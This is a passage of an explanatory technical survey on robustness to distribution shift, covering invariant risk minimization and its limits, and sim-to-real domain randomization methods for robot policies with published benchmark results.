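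Unstable features can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose two unstable features have equal noise. For the positive class, they average 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, with the signs reversed for the negative class. Each feature changes between environments, but their sum averages 4 in both. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and IRM favors using it because it lowers the training error. If both features change sign in deployment, the sum predicts the wrong class. A third environment in which both features average 1 would show that the sum is unstable, since it would average only 2 there. In general, each environment adds an equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and each unstable feature adds an unknown.

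Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a large enough set of diverse environments suffices for linear models, but they hoped that two would often be enough in practice. The coloured digits are a favourable case because they have two training environments and only one unstable feature. Photographs have many more unstable features, including background, lighting, viewpoint and camera.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal one near the training environments and like ordinary training everywhere else. With many unstable features, its IRM penalty is tiny, and telling it apart from the ideal predictor would take exponentially many examples. If the unstable features reverse their link to the label strongly enough in deployment, it can be wrong on more than 97% of new examples. A low penalty therefore does not guarantee robustness far from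 the training environments. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a predictor, and on the coloured digits it evidently didn't. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments, ordinary training should do just as well.

### Ordinary training as a baseline

Tests on photographs soon raised doubts. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets, each with data from several environments. They compared nine algorithms under three rules for choosing settings and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialised results. Both had also worked on IRM, so they had no obvious motive to favour ordinary training. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because the developer has no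 deployment data to tune them on.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports results on five of these datasets. Ordinary training averaged 63.3% accuracy, IRM 61.6%, and GroupDRO, which minimises the error in the worst training environment, 60.9%. Two other specialised methods averaged 63.4% and 63.6%. IRM did slightly better than ordinary training on two datasets, and most of its deficit came from a third, DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ordinary training scored 40.9%.

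These benchmarks are a hard test for IRM because each dataset has only four or six environments, including the one reserved for testing. By Rosenfeld's count, that is probably far too few. The benchmarks may also favor ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when people label pictures by looking at them, the relationship between picture and label is often the same across environments, so a model that learns it well has less to gain from invariance. They expect more benefit when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray.

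*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that the penalty itself may do harm, by raising the training error so much that performance suffers in new environments too. It suggests minimising the penalty only among models that already have the lowest training error. That makes sense if the stable features are enough to reach that error. On the coloured digits they are not, so with plenty of data this remedy would keep the model that relies on colour.

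### Shifts along unseen directions

More environments help only if they move the data in new directions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate how well any method could do when deployment moves in a direction that no training environment showed. They use a linear model:

Xₑ = Aₑ + η
Yₑ = β*ᵀXₑ + ξ

Xₑ contains the inputs in environment e. Aₑ is the shift that this environment adds, and η is the variation that all environments share. The vector β* contains each input's true effect on the target Y, and ξ is everything else that influences Y. Hidden causes may affect both η and ξ, so an input can be correlated with Y for reasons other than its true effect. One training environment is the reference and has no shift.

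Comparing environments separates true effects from hidden correlations. Let Σ_η be the covariance of η, Σ_ηξ the covariance between η and ξ, and Mₑ the average of AₑAₑᵀ. Then

reference environment: E[X₀Y₀] = Σ_η β* + Σ_ηξ
shifted environment: E[XₑYₑ] = (Σ_η + Mₑ)β* + Σ_ηξ

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves Mₑβ*. The data therefore determine β* only along the directions in which some environment moved the inputs, which together form the space S of seen directions. Along any other direction, a different true effect with a matching change in the hidden correlation would fit the training data equally well, so even unlimited data from the same environments would not determine β* there.

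Kostin and colleagues let deployment shift the inputs with a second moment of at most γM_seen + γ′RRᵀ. M_seen describes shifts within S. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors along the unseen directions in which deployment may move, and γ and γ′ set the strength of each part. For a model with weights β, the worst-case error is

error in the reference environment + γ(β^S − β)ᵀM_seen(β^S − β) + γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)².

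Here β^S is the part of β* along S, which the data determine, and ‖Rᵀβ‖ is the size of the model's weights along the unseen directions. The unknown part of β* could be arbitrarily large, so the developer has to assume some limit C on the length of β*. The unknown part then has length at most C_ker = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²).

The last term is easiest to derive for a single unseen direction. If deployment moves the input a distance a in that direction, the target changes by a times the true effect b*, while the prediction changes by a times the model's weight b. The squared error from this shift is a²(b* − b)², and its average is γ′(b* − b)² if a² averages γ′. Since b* may lie anywhere between −C_ker and C_ker, the worst case is a true effect of size C_ker with the opposite sign to b, which makes the gap between b* and b equal to C_ker + |b|.

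Even a model with zero weight on the unseen direction has a penalty of γ′C_ker², because the target may still change when the prediction doesn't. No choice of weights can remove this term, so the best achievable error grows linearly with γ′. Because γ′ measures the squared size of the shift, a shift twice as long adds four times as much error. Along seen directions, however, the model can match its weights to β^S, and the best achievable error levels off as γ grows. The coverage theorem for penalties makes the same distinction between directions inside and outside the training variation.

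Suppose that C_ker = 1 and γ′ = 4. A model with a weight of 0.5 on the unseen direction has a penalty of 4 × (1 + 0.5)² = 9, and a model with zero weight has a penalty of 4. The actual added error depends on the true effect:

| True effect along the unseen direction | Added error with weight 0.5 | Added error with weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 4 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 9 | 4 |

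Giving the input zero weight is best in the worst case, and also on average if positive and negative effects are equally likely. But it discards a predictor that may have been useful in every training environment, and if no shift comes, the developer has given up that predictor for no benefit. In this example, the input would have to reduce the ordinary error by more than 5 to justify the weight of 0.5 in the worst case. With γ′ = 0.1, a reduction of 0.125 would be enough. Kostin and colleagues prove that the best model gives these directions no weight when the unseen shift is above a certain strength, but can give them some weight when the shift is weaker. A developer with good reason to think that hidden causes are weak could also keep more of the weight, since the correlation in the training data would then be close to the true effect.

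To test this on real data, Kostin and colleagues used measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most closely related to it. The training data came from untreated cells plus 20 cells in which experimenters had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. For testing, they combined new cells with the same gene suppressed and cells with one of the other two predictor genes suppressed. Cells with these unseen shifts made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test data.

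Anchor regression and a related method, DRIG, did best when there were no unseen shifts. When the test included any, both did worse than ordinary least squares. In those tests, Kostin's method, which minimises the worst-case error described above, did better than both, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error also stayed fairly steady as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably.

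The reversal probably happened because a model that relies less on the suppressed gene has to rely more on the other two. If so, protecting the model against a known shift made it more vulnerable to an unknown one, much as training with Gaussian noise made image classifiers worse in fog. The experiment is small, with three inputs per problem, and it used one fixed strength for each method (γ = 50 for anchor regression, C_ker = 1 for the new method), so other settings might narrow the gaps. Still, anchor regression or DRIG would have scored best on a benchmark whose test shifts all follow directions seen in training, and either would have been the wrong choice for most of these tests.

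Kostin and colleagues suggest that their calculation could also help choose the next experiment. A developer would work out which of the possible true effects that fit the data would make the current model perform worst, then collect data from an environment that moves the inputs in the corresponding direction. To do this, the developer needs a list of conditions that could be changed.

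## How developers list and rank candidate factors

Developers need a list of candidate factors and a way to decide which are worth varying. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) observe in *DrEureka* that experienced practitioners usually choose by hand which simulator parameters to randomize and over what ranges, and that these choices strongly affect the resulting policy.

### Where the lists come from

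Developers can most easily get a list of candidate factors from the simulator's settings. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab has ready-made functions for randomizing friction, mass, gravity, joint properties, textures and more. For a four-legged robot, Ma and colleagues worked from 13 such settings, including ground friction, motor strength, extra weight on the body and random pushes. A developer can vary any of these with a line of code, but the list contains only what the simulator's programmers chose to model.

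Existing benchmarks provide organised lists of factors. LIBERO-Plus, a robot benchmark from 2025, groups factors under seven headings: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background texture and sensor noise. A developer who thinks of robustness as a matter of physics could easily leave instruction wording off their own list.

Makers of automated vehicles start by listing the conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to work, known as its *operational design domain*, rather than the conditions their simulator can produce. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) provides a hierarchy of these conditions, which covers scenery such as junctions and lane markings, environmental conditions such as rain and darkness, and moving elements such as other traffic. A developer who works through the hierarchy has to decide what to do about fog even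 if the simulator has no fog.

Developers can also learn from past failures, which reveal factors they would not find with any hierarchy. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) tested robots that had learned from human operators to put a bowl in a drawer. After the researchers rearranged the furniture, the robots mostly failed to grasp the drawer handle. Baik and Lee attribute this to the demonstrations. The operators had approached the handle along much the same path every time, so a slight over-rotation put the robot in an unfamiliar situation. The approach path isn't an obvious factor to randomize, but anyone who had watched this failure would add it to the list. Developers can find factors this way only after something has gone wrong, preferably in a test.

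Engineers can also reason from the physics of the task. Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, trained a policy for a 12-ton excavator that digs obstacles out of the ground. A bucket can't pick up a buried beam without also scooping up soil, so they varied the soil's friction, the mass and size of its particles, and the heaps covering the obstacle. They also compared the simulator with the real machine, and found that changing the soil's mass in the simulator produced bucket paths that spanned those of the real excavator. Engineers can use this kind of comparison to check a list, but only to confirm factors they already suspected.

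### What a long list leaves out

Baik and Lee trained a *vision-language-action (VLA) model* entirely in simulated kitchens. A VLA model is a robot policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. They publish their whole list of factors in a randomization table with 41 rows.

| Category | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2 | Position (standard deviation 3 cm), rotation (up to 5° either way) |
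| Kitchen | 12 | 5 layouts, 33 wall materials, cabinet height, friction of handles |
| Objects | 14 | 80 mugs, mass from 0.1 to 0.5 kg, colour, centre of mass |
| Robot | 10 | Starting position anywhere free in the room, strength of the joint controllers |
| Lighting | 3 | Brightness over an eightfold range, colour temperature, tint |

The table has no row for image noise, the camera lens, the delay between a command and the movement, the slope of the floor or the wording of the instruction. It also has no row for the position of the lamps, although a robot that starts anywhere in the room will see light fall from many directions.

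Some of these omissions are harmless. Kitchen floors are nearly level, and a robot that always carries the same camera doesn't need to cope with other lenses, provided the simulated lens matches the real one. Omitting control delay is more worrying, because in Peng and colleagues' puck task, fixing the time between actions hurt performance more than fixing any other group of parameters. Wording could matter too, since people at home will phrase requests differently. Baik and Lee gave every model they compared the same prompts, so their tests can't show whether wording matters.

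Baik and Lee could use narrow ranges for the robot's own mechanics because they had calibrated the simulator before generating data. They ran 4,096 candidate settings in parallel and kept the one that best reproduced the real arm's movements, which reduced the average error in the gripper's position from 83 to 13 millimetres. A factor that a developer can measure, and that will stay the same in deployment, needs little variation in training.

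The list as a whole seems to have worked. The model completed 54% of the subgoals in a mock kitchen, 57% in a pantry and about 58% in a real home, although the mix of tasks differed. Baik and Lee also fine-tuned a comparison model, π0.5, on 200 real demonstrations per task from the mock kitchen. It completed 68% of the subgoals there, but only 21% in the pantry and 29% in the home. Baik and Lee did not isolate the effect of any single factor, so another team could copy all 41 rows without knowing which ones matter.

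Part of the success may come from factors outside the table. Baik and Lee also ran an early version of the model in simulated environments that other teams had built, and trained on about 22,000 recordings of those runs. This raised the share of subgoals completed in the mock kitchen from 39% to 54%. Those environments probably differ from Baik and Lee's own kitchens in ways that nobody wrote down. But the recordings also contained retries after mistakes, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the retries from the effect of the new environments.

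### Asking a language model to choose

Ma and colleagues automated the choice of factors and ranges. Their method, DrEureka, has four steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, writes reward functions for the task, with instructions to include safe and smooth motion. The best of these in simulation trains an initial policy, with all physical parameters at their default values.
2. A program changes one parameter at a time, trying values of very different sizes, and runs the initial policy without further training. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the bounds for that parameter.
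3. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the parameters and their bounds. It picks the parameters to randomize and a range for each. Ma and colleagues collected 16 independent answers.
4. They trained policies on each of the 16 configurations and tested all of them on the real robot.

The bounds from the second step describe only what the initial policy can tolerate in simulation. For ground friction they ran from 0 to 10, although few real surfaces have a coefficient much above 1. GPT-4 then guesses which values are likely in the real world. For example, it chose the lower half of the range for bounciness because the task did not involve bouncing. It also varied gravity slightly to imitate gentle slopes, which is a rather clever way to use an existing simulator parameter to represent a condition that nobody had listed.

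Ma and colleagues compared several ways of setting the randomization by testing policies on a real four-legged robot, which was supposed to run along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. All the policies in this table used the same GPT-4 reward function.

| Randomization in training | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.21 |
| Ranges designed by human experts | 1.35 |
| Full ranges from step 2 | 1.43 |
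| Random choices within those ranges | 0.98 |
| GPT-4's choices, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4's choices, best of 16 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4's choices without the bounds | 0.09 |

The fair comparison is between 1.66 and 1.35, because Ma and colleagues could identify the best of the 16 only by testing them all on the robot. The human experts had also designed their ranges for a different reward function, though their ranges and reward function together were no faster, at 1.32. The advantage over the full ranges is less certain, because speeds with the full ranges had a standard deviation of 0.45, about twice the gap between the two averages.

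When GPT-4 worked without the bounds, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and many triggered the motors' protective cut-off. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the experts' public ranges, since it would then not have needed the bounds. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4, and a current one might need less help.

On a second task, turning a cube in a robot hand, the average GPT-4 configuration produced more rotation than the experts' (4.7 against 3.2 radians), but it dropped the cube sooner. In a third task, the four-legged robot had to balance on a yoga ball, and the simulator could not model an unlisted factor, the ball's deformation. The policy kept the robot on a real ball for 15 seconds on average in the lab, where the robot was loosely strapped to a person, and for over four minutes outdoors. The robot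 also stayed on while the ball deflated. Varying the listed factors may have protected the policy against the unlisted one, but Ma and colleagues report no policy trained without randomization for this task, so the randomization may not be the reason it succeeded.

Nobody asked GPT-4 which conditions were missing from the simulator, which would have been a cheap question and perhaps the more valuable one.

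### Ranking factors by ablation

Peng and colleagues ranked the parameters of the puck task by *ablation*, holding one group fixed at a time and measuring how far success fell. Kadokawa and colleagues did the same for three groups of factors in the excavator simulator. With everything varied, the policy removed the obstacle in 91.2% of trials, averaged over seven obstacle shapes. Success fell to 61.4% without variation in the soil, 69.2% without variation in the obstacles, and 76.5% without variation in the camera's pose and depth readings. Each figure averages five training runs, and omitting soil variation reduced success the most for all seven shapes, so soil's top ranking looks reliable.

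Testing groups of factors instead of single factors saves training time. A policy took up to three days to train, so four conditions with five runs each could occupy one machine for two months. But testing a group doesn't show the developer which of its factors matters. The soil result, for example, could come mostly from friction or from the heaps on top of the obstacle.

The ranking also depends on the test. Kadokawa and colleagues ran these ablations in the same randomized simulator that they used for training, where the camera moved by at most 10 centimetres in each direction. If the camera could move by 50 centimetres on a building site, camera variation might rank first. On the real excavator, they compared only the fully randomized policy, which succeeded in more than 90% of trials, with one that lacked all three groups, which succeeded in less than 20%. This comparison confirms that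 the three groups are valuable together, but not how they rank against each other.

A developer can also start with no variation and add one factor at a time. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, using a VLA model on five tasks for a two-armed robot. Every version trained on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, so adding factors did not add data. The table gives success on the real robot, averaged over the five tasks.

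| Factors varied in training | Real-robot success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that spatial factors (table height and camera position) matter more than appearance, which fits the factory arm's trouble with a camera hung too high. But part of the ranking depends on how they varied each factor. In these runs they drew new values once per episode. When they moved the camera at every frame instead, success with camera variation alone rose from 20.8% to 26.7%, level with table height. Changing the background at every frame raised success with background variation alone to 21.0%, level with the original camera result. The timing of the variation can therefore change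 a factor's success rate by at least as much as the gap between neighbouring factors in the table.

Rankings from other tasks differ considerably from Jin's. Distracting objects come last in Jin's table, but when Tobin and colleagues trained their detector without them, its error in cluttered scenes quadrupled. Lighting contributed little in Jin's tests, but *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) found that coloured lights and a wide, exponential spread of brightness consistently helped detectors trained on synthetic images of industrial parts. Lighting may have mattered more there because shiny metal parts change their appearance with the light far more than a cup does. Random surface materials and letting the simulated parts fall into place under gravity also helped consistently. A published ranking is a reasonable source of candidates for a new task, but I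 would not trust it to rule a factor out.

### Interactions between factors

Changing one factor at a time gives misleading results when the value of one factor depends on another. Suppose a factory changes both the lamps and the camera position, and a policy copes only if training varied both:

| | Lighting fixed | Lighting varied |
|---|---|---|
| Camera fixed | 20% | 20% |
| Camera varied | 20% | 60% |

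A developer who starts with nothing varied and adds one factor at a time sees no gain from either, and may drop both. Starting with both factors varied and removing one at a time would show that both matter, because each removal loses 40 points.

Factors can also overlap, and then removing them one at a time understates their value. If varying either factor alone adds 30 points and varying both adds 35, removing one loses only 5. A developer who concluded that neither matters and dropped both would lose all 35.

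The two robot studies seem to contain one case of overlapping factors and one of independent factors. In Jin's results, the gains from varying each of the five factors alone add up to 48 points, but varying all five together gains only 31. Table height and camera position are likely to overlap, because raising the table and lowering the camera both make objects look larger. The overlap can't be complete, since the gripper has to stop higher above a raised table. In the excavator study, the drops from removing each of the three groups separately add up to 67 points, while removing all three together lowers success by 59. This is roughly what we would expect if unfamiliar soil, an unfamiliar obstacle and a displaced camera could each spoil a dig independently. Compounding the three proportional losses predicts 39% success with none of the groups varied, and the actual rate was 32.5%.

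Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which most pairs of environmental factors did not compound each other's effects. That work concerned how much harder a test becomes when two conditions change at once, not whether a model learns the same thing from two kinds of training variation. Jin's own results suggest that it often does.

Statisticians have addressed this problem since the 1920s with *factorial designs*, which test factors in combination so that every run provides information about every factor. In the lighting and camera example, a factorial design needs all four cells of the table. Varying the camera gains 0 points with fixed lighting and 40 with varied lighting, so its average effect is 20. The interaction, by convention half the difference between those two gains, is also 20. Because the interaction is as large as the average effect, the developer should not judge the camera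 on its own.

Five factors have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but half of them are enough if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. The developer can train one policy for each of the 16 combinations in which an odd number of factors vary (five with one factor, ten with three and one with all five) to estimate all five average effects and all ten pairwise interactions. Each average effect comes from comparing eight policies with eight others, so the luck of a single training run matters less. Jin and colleagues had already trained nine of the 16. Training the other seven, which each vary three factors, would have shown which pairs overlap.

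With more factors, the developer has to give up more information. Sixteen runs are enough to screen the four-legged robot's 13 parameters, whereas testing every combination would take 8,192. But such a small design mixes each factor's effect with interactions between other factors, so it is best for picking a few candidates to study more carefully.

The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi adapted these designs to products that have to work in conditions their makers don't control. He distinguished *control factors*, which the designer sets, from *noise factors*, such as temperature, humidity and wear, which vary in use. In a well-known case from the 1950s, a tile maker's kiln heated unevenly and produced tiles of different sizes. The company changed the clay recipe so that temperature affected their size less, instead of rebuilding the kiln.

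In Taguchi's method, engineers test every candidate design under the same planned set of noise conditions and look for one with good average performance and little spread. For a robot, the designs would be training recipes and the noise conditions would be test scenes. Sixteen recipes and eight scenes require 128 tests but only 16 training runs, which suits simulation, where testing a policy takes far less compute than training it. Statisticians have criticised Taguchi's own plans for neglecting interactions among the control factors, so the 16 recipes should come from an experimental design like the one above.

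### Factored scaling curves

Ablations and factorial designs measure how much varying a factor has helped so far. A developer with money for 100 more demonstrations wants to know how much the next ones will help. These can differ because varying a factor may have been essential at first, while more data on it would now add little.

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate the future gain from data the developer already has. Their dataset contains demonstrations that each vary one factor, such as lighting or camera position. For each factor, the procedure is as follows:

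1. Remove all the demonstrations that vary this factor, leaving m others.
2. Add them back in steps. At each step, train a policy on the m + n demonstrations and measure its success in a set of target conditions.
3. Fit the curve: success ≈ 1 − a(n + m)^b, where a is positive and b is negative.
4. Extend the curve to predict the gain from the planned number of new demonstrations.

Four steps are often enough for a good fit. The failure rate is a(n + m)^b, which plots as a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic.

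Suppose a dataset has 180 demonstrations, 60 of which vary the factors in question, so m is 120. The policy fails in 60% of trials when trained without those 60 demonstrations and in 50% when trained with them. This gives b = ln(0.5/0.6) / ln(180/120) ≈ −0.45. With 100 more demonstrations, the predicted failure rate is 0.5 × (280/180)^−0.45, or about 41%, which is a gain of 9 points.

The developer can then divide the budget in proportion to the predicted gains. If the gains for three factors are 10, 6 and 4 points, 100 new demonstrations split into 50, 30 and 20. The developer can instead spend all 100 on the factor with the highest predicted gain. To save training runs, Zha and colleagues usually paired factors and fitted one curve per pair, which took 12 policies for five factors.

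They tested the method on five simulated tasks, starting from 150 or 240 demonstrations. The table gives average success after collecting more.

| How the new demonstrations were divided | 20 more | 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling curves, everything to the top pair | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Scaling curves, proportional split | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| Everything to the factor with the lowest success | 50.8% | 58.5% |
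| Equally among the factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Re-Mix | 45.0% | 47.2% |

Re-Mix is an earlier method that computes the shares by optimizing for the groups of data a model handles worst. With 100 demonstrations, the proportional split did no better than choosing the factor with the lowest success. Almost all of the curve-based method's advantage came from concentrating on one pair. On the task of pulling a cube with a tool, with only visual factors varied, concentrating on one pair reached 83.5% and the proportional split 49.8%. When the curves for a pick-and-place task predicted similar gains for every pair, the proportional split did better, with 70.2% against 62.0%. Zha and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on one pair when it stands out and using the proportional split when none does.

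Collecting new demonstrations only for the top pair of factors also stops working well once data is plentiful. One experiment on a peg-insertion task started with 480 demonstrations and added 250. Success was 55.4% when all 250 went to the top pair, 61.4% with equal shares and 69.1% with the proportional split. More data on the top pair had probably stopped helping.

Success also sometimes fell as data increased. On the visual cube task, equal shares gave 62.7% success after 20 new demonstrations but only 56.6% after 100. The fitted curve cannot represent such drops because it can never go down. Some of them are probably due to chance variation between training runs, and if so, gaps of a few points between methods mean little.

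In tests on a real robot, Zha and colleagues collected up to 100 more demonstrations and beat the best alternative by as much as 26 points. Each policy had only about 15 trials, so a 26-point gap is a difference of about four trials. The method's lead on all the real tasks is more convincing than any single gap. The best factors to vary changed with the task, even with the same robot and pre-trained model. According to the curves, they were table texture and lighting for putting a computer mouse in a drawer, and camera position and distracting objects for one version of folding a towel.

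Measuring success on a real robot for every point on every curve is laborious, so Zha and colleagues tried a substitute that needs only photographs of the target scenes. It measures how closely the policy's internal representation of each target image matches that of the nearest training image. In simulation, this worked about as well as measured success on some tasks. But on the cube task with spatial factors included, it led to 73.4% success after 100 new demonstrations, compared with 78.5% from splitting them equally among the factors.

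Both versions require someone to choose a target distribution. If the target conditions never vary a factor, its curve gives no reason to collect more data on it, however much that factor will change in deployment. Zha and colleagues left table height out of their real-robot tests because it was hard to change in their lab, but it was the most valuable single factor in Jin's experiments.

The excavator study has a similar gap, because Kadokawa and colleagues trained and tested only on ground that was uneven but not sloping. They warn that the force of digging on a slope could lift the machine or make it slide. Their ablation ranks soil above obstacles and obstacles above the camera, but it cannot rank slope, because they did not train or test any policy on one.

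## How wide to make the variation, and what too much costs

After choosing which factors to vary, developers have to decide how far to vary each one. A range that is too narrow will not include the height of the factory's camera, but one that is too wide also causes problems. If developers move the factory arm's simulated camera by a metre in each direction, some simulated cameras will hang 20 centimetres above the table and see only a part or two, and the arm will learn little from those attempts.

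Developers set ranges in four main ways:

| Method | What the developer supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by hand | A judgment about plausible values | One range for the whole of training |
| Grown as the policy improves | Starting values and two performance thresholds | Ranges about as wide as the policy can handle |
| Widened under a constraint | Outer limits, a definition of success and a minimum success rate | The most varied distribution that keeps to that rate |
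| Fitted to real data | A first guess and some runs on the real robot | A distribution suited to that robot |

### Ranges fixed by hand

Peng and colleagues chose their fiftyfold range for the puck's friction by hand, and Tobin and colleagues did the same for their box of camera positions. DrEureka has a language model choose the range, but the range is still fixed during training. Fixed ranges are simple and let developers use what they know about the real system, but they can go out of date.

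OpenAI spent months tuning the ranges of variation used to train a robot hand to turn a block to requested orientations, according to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The resulting policy averaged 18.8 successful turns in a row. After changes to the hardware, the same policy averaged 4.0, and a new policy trained on the old ranges in an updated simulator averaged 2.7.

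### Ranges that grow as the policy improves

Akkaya and colleagues replaced this tuning with *automatic domain randomization*. Each parameter has a uniform distribution between a lower and an upper end, and the procedure moves the ends during training:

1. Start every range at a single value, measured on the real robot where possible.
2. Train the policy on values drawn from the current ranges.
3. Now and then, pick one parameter and one end of its range at random. Hold the parameter at that end, draw the others as usual, run the policy and record how well it does.
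4. Once an end has enough results, average them. If the average is above the upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below the lower threshold, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone. Then discard the results and continue.

For the factory arm, the camera's range would start at exactly 1.20 metres. With steps of one centimetre, the upper end would reach 1.35 metres after 15 successful tests. Testing at the ends matters because an average over the whole range could hide failures there.

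Akkaya and colleagues compare policies by averaging the logarithm of the range widths over all parameters. An increase of 0.69 means the ranges have doubled in width on average. The table shows their results for turning the block, from ten real trials per policy with at most 50 successes per trial.

| Ranges in training | Average log width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
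| Fixed by hand, 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, larger scale | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest scale | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fair comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days, which differed only in their ranges. They did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the policy with automatic ranges had 13.3 successes and the one with fixed ranges had 2.7. The other rows can't show how much width matters, because the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer.

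Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning. Akkaya's team trained policies from scratch on ranges fixed at various widths. All of them learned more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew, and those with the widest ranges learned slowest.

The team then used the method on a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. The test sequence had 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. With hand-set ranges the policy averaged 1.8 steps before failing, and with automatic ranges and the same amount of training it averaged 3.8. The best policy, after months of training at a larger scale, averaged 26.8 steps. It completed at least half the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles. With cameras alone, the same policy averaged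 12.8 steps and never finished.

Range width was probably not the only reason for the improvement. The second-best policy had almost the same average log width as the best (0.467 against 0.479) but averaged only 17.8 steps. With ten trials each, the difference in steps could also be due to chance. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total, which few other teams had the resources to run in 2019.

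Automatic domain randomization widens a factor's range when the policy performs well enough, whether or not deployment requires it. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, though gravity on the real robot hand would always be 9.8. The method also cannot vary a factor that nobody listed. Akkaya's team tried to allow for unlisted effects by adding disturbances from random neural networks. Their hand could still turn the cube in a rubber glove, and with some of its fingers tied together, but they did not measure how much worse it performed.

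### Widening under a constraint

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turn the same idea into an optimization problem. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for

the distribution ν with the largest entropy H(ν), such that the policy's success rate under ν is at least α.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is largest when every allowed value is equally likely. After each batch of training, the method looks for a nearby distribution that is more spread out but should keep the success rate above α. It estimates that rate by reweighting episodes it already has. If the new distribution makes slippery surfaces twice as likely, episodes on slippery surfaces count double. Every episode therefore helps adjust every range, whereas a boundary test in OpenAI's method helps adjust only one end of one range. If success falls below α, the method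 moves to a nearby distribution where the policy succeeds more often.

Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a motorised cart that has to hold its position on a slope. If the motor can push with at most half the cart's weight, the steepest slope it can hold is 30°, because sin 30° = 0.5. If training slopes are drawn uniformly from −W to W degrees and the policy masters every physically possible slope, its success rate is 30/W for W above 30. The range stops growing when this rate falls to α, which happens at about 33° for α = 0.9 and at 60° for α = 0.5. At 60°, half the training episodes are impossible. In their experiment, the policies learned to handle all the possible slopes at every α tested, without anyone having to work out the 30° limit in advance.

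They also compared methods on a real robot arm that pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 centimetres of a target. They varied 17 parameters. LSDR, an earlier method included in the table, adjusts the training distribution so that the policy does well over a reference range.

| Training | Success in simulation, over the full range | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
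| Full range from the start | 0% | 0% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

DORAEMON succeeded only four more times than LSDR in 30 real trials each, a difference that could be luck. It is much clearer that training on the full range failed, because all ten policies trained that way learned nothing useful. Setting very wide ranges to be safe may produce a worse robot than varying nothing.

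With DORAEMON, performance declined late in training on two of six simulated benchmarks, probably because the policy met too many very hard or impossible conditions. Results also depend heavily on how the developer defines success. On a simulated hopping robot, DORAEMON let typical performance fall as far as the definition allowed so that it could widen the ranges. If the developer sets a low bar for success, the policy will handle a wide range of conditions but perform only moderately well.

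### Fitting the range to real data

Developers who have the real robot can use it to correct their ranges. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) presents SimOpt, which searches for simulator settings that reproduce the robot's movements. A policy trains in simulations whose parameters are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, then runs a few times on the real robot. It also runs in thousands of simulations with different parameter values. SimOpt measures how much each simulated movement differs from the real one, shifts the Gaussian a limited distance towards the values that match best, and repeats the cycle.

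Chebotar's team needed few real runs. After two rounds of three real runs each, one robot swung a peg on a soft rope into a hole in 90% of 20 trials. Another opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round. Developers don't have to score the real runs, which helps when a camera can't see everything the score depends on.

A good match does not prove the fitted values are right. In the peg task, the fitted distribution linked the joints' compliance to their damping, because an error in one can compensate for an error in the other. Such errors may do no harm in the movements SimOpt compared but could matter in others.

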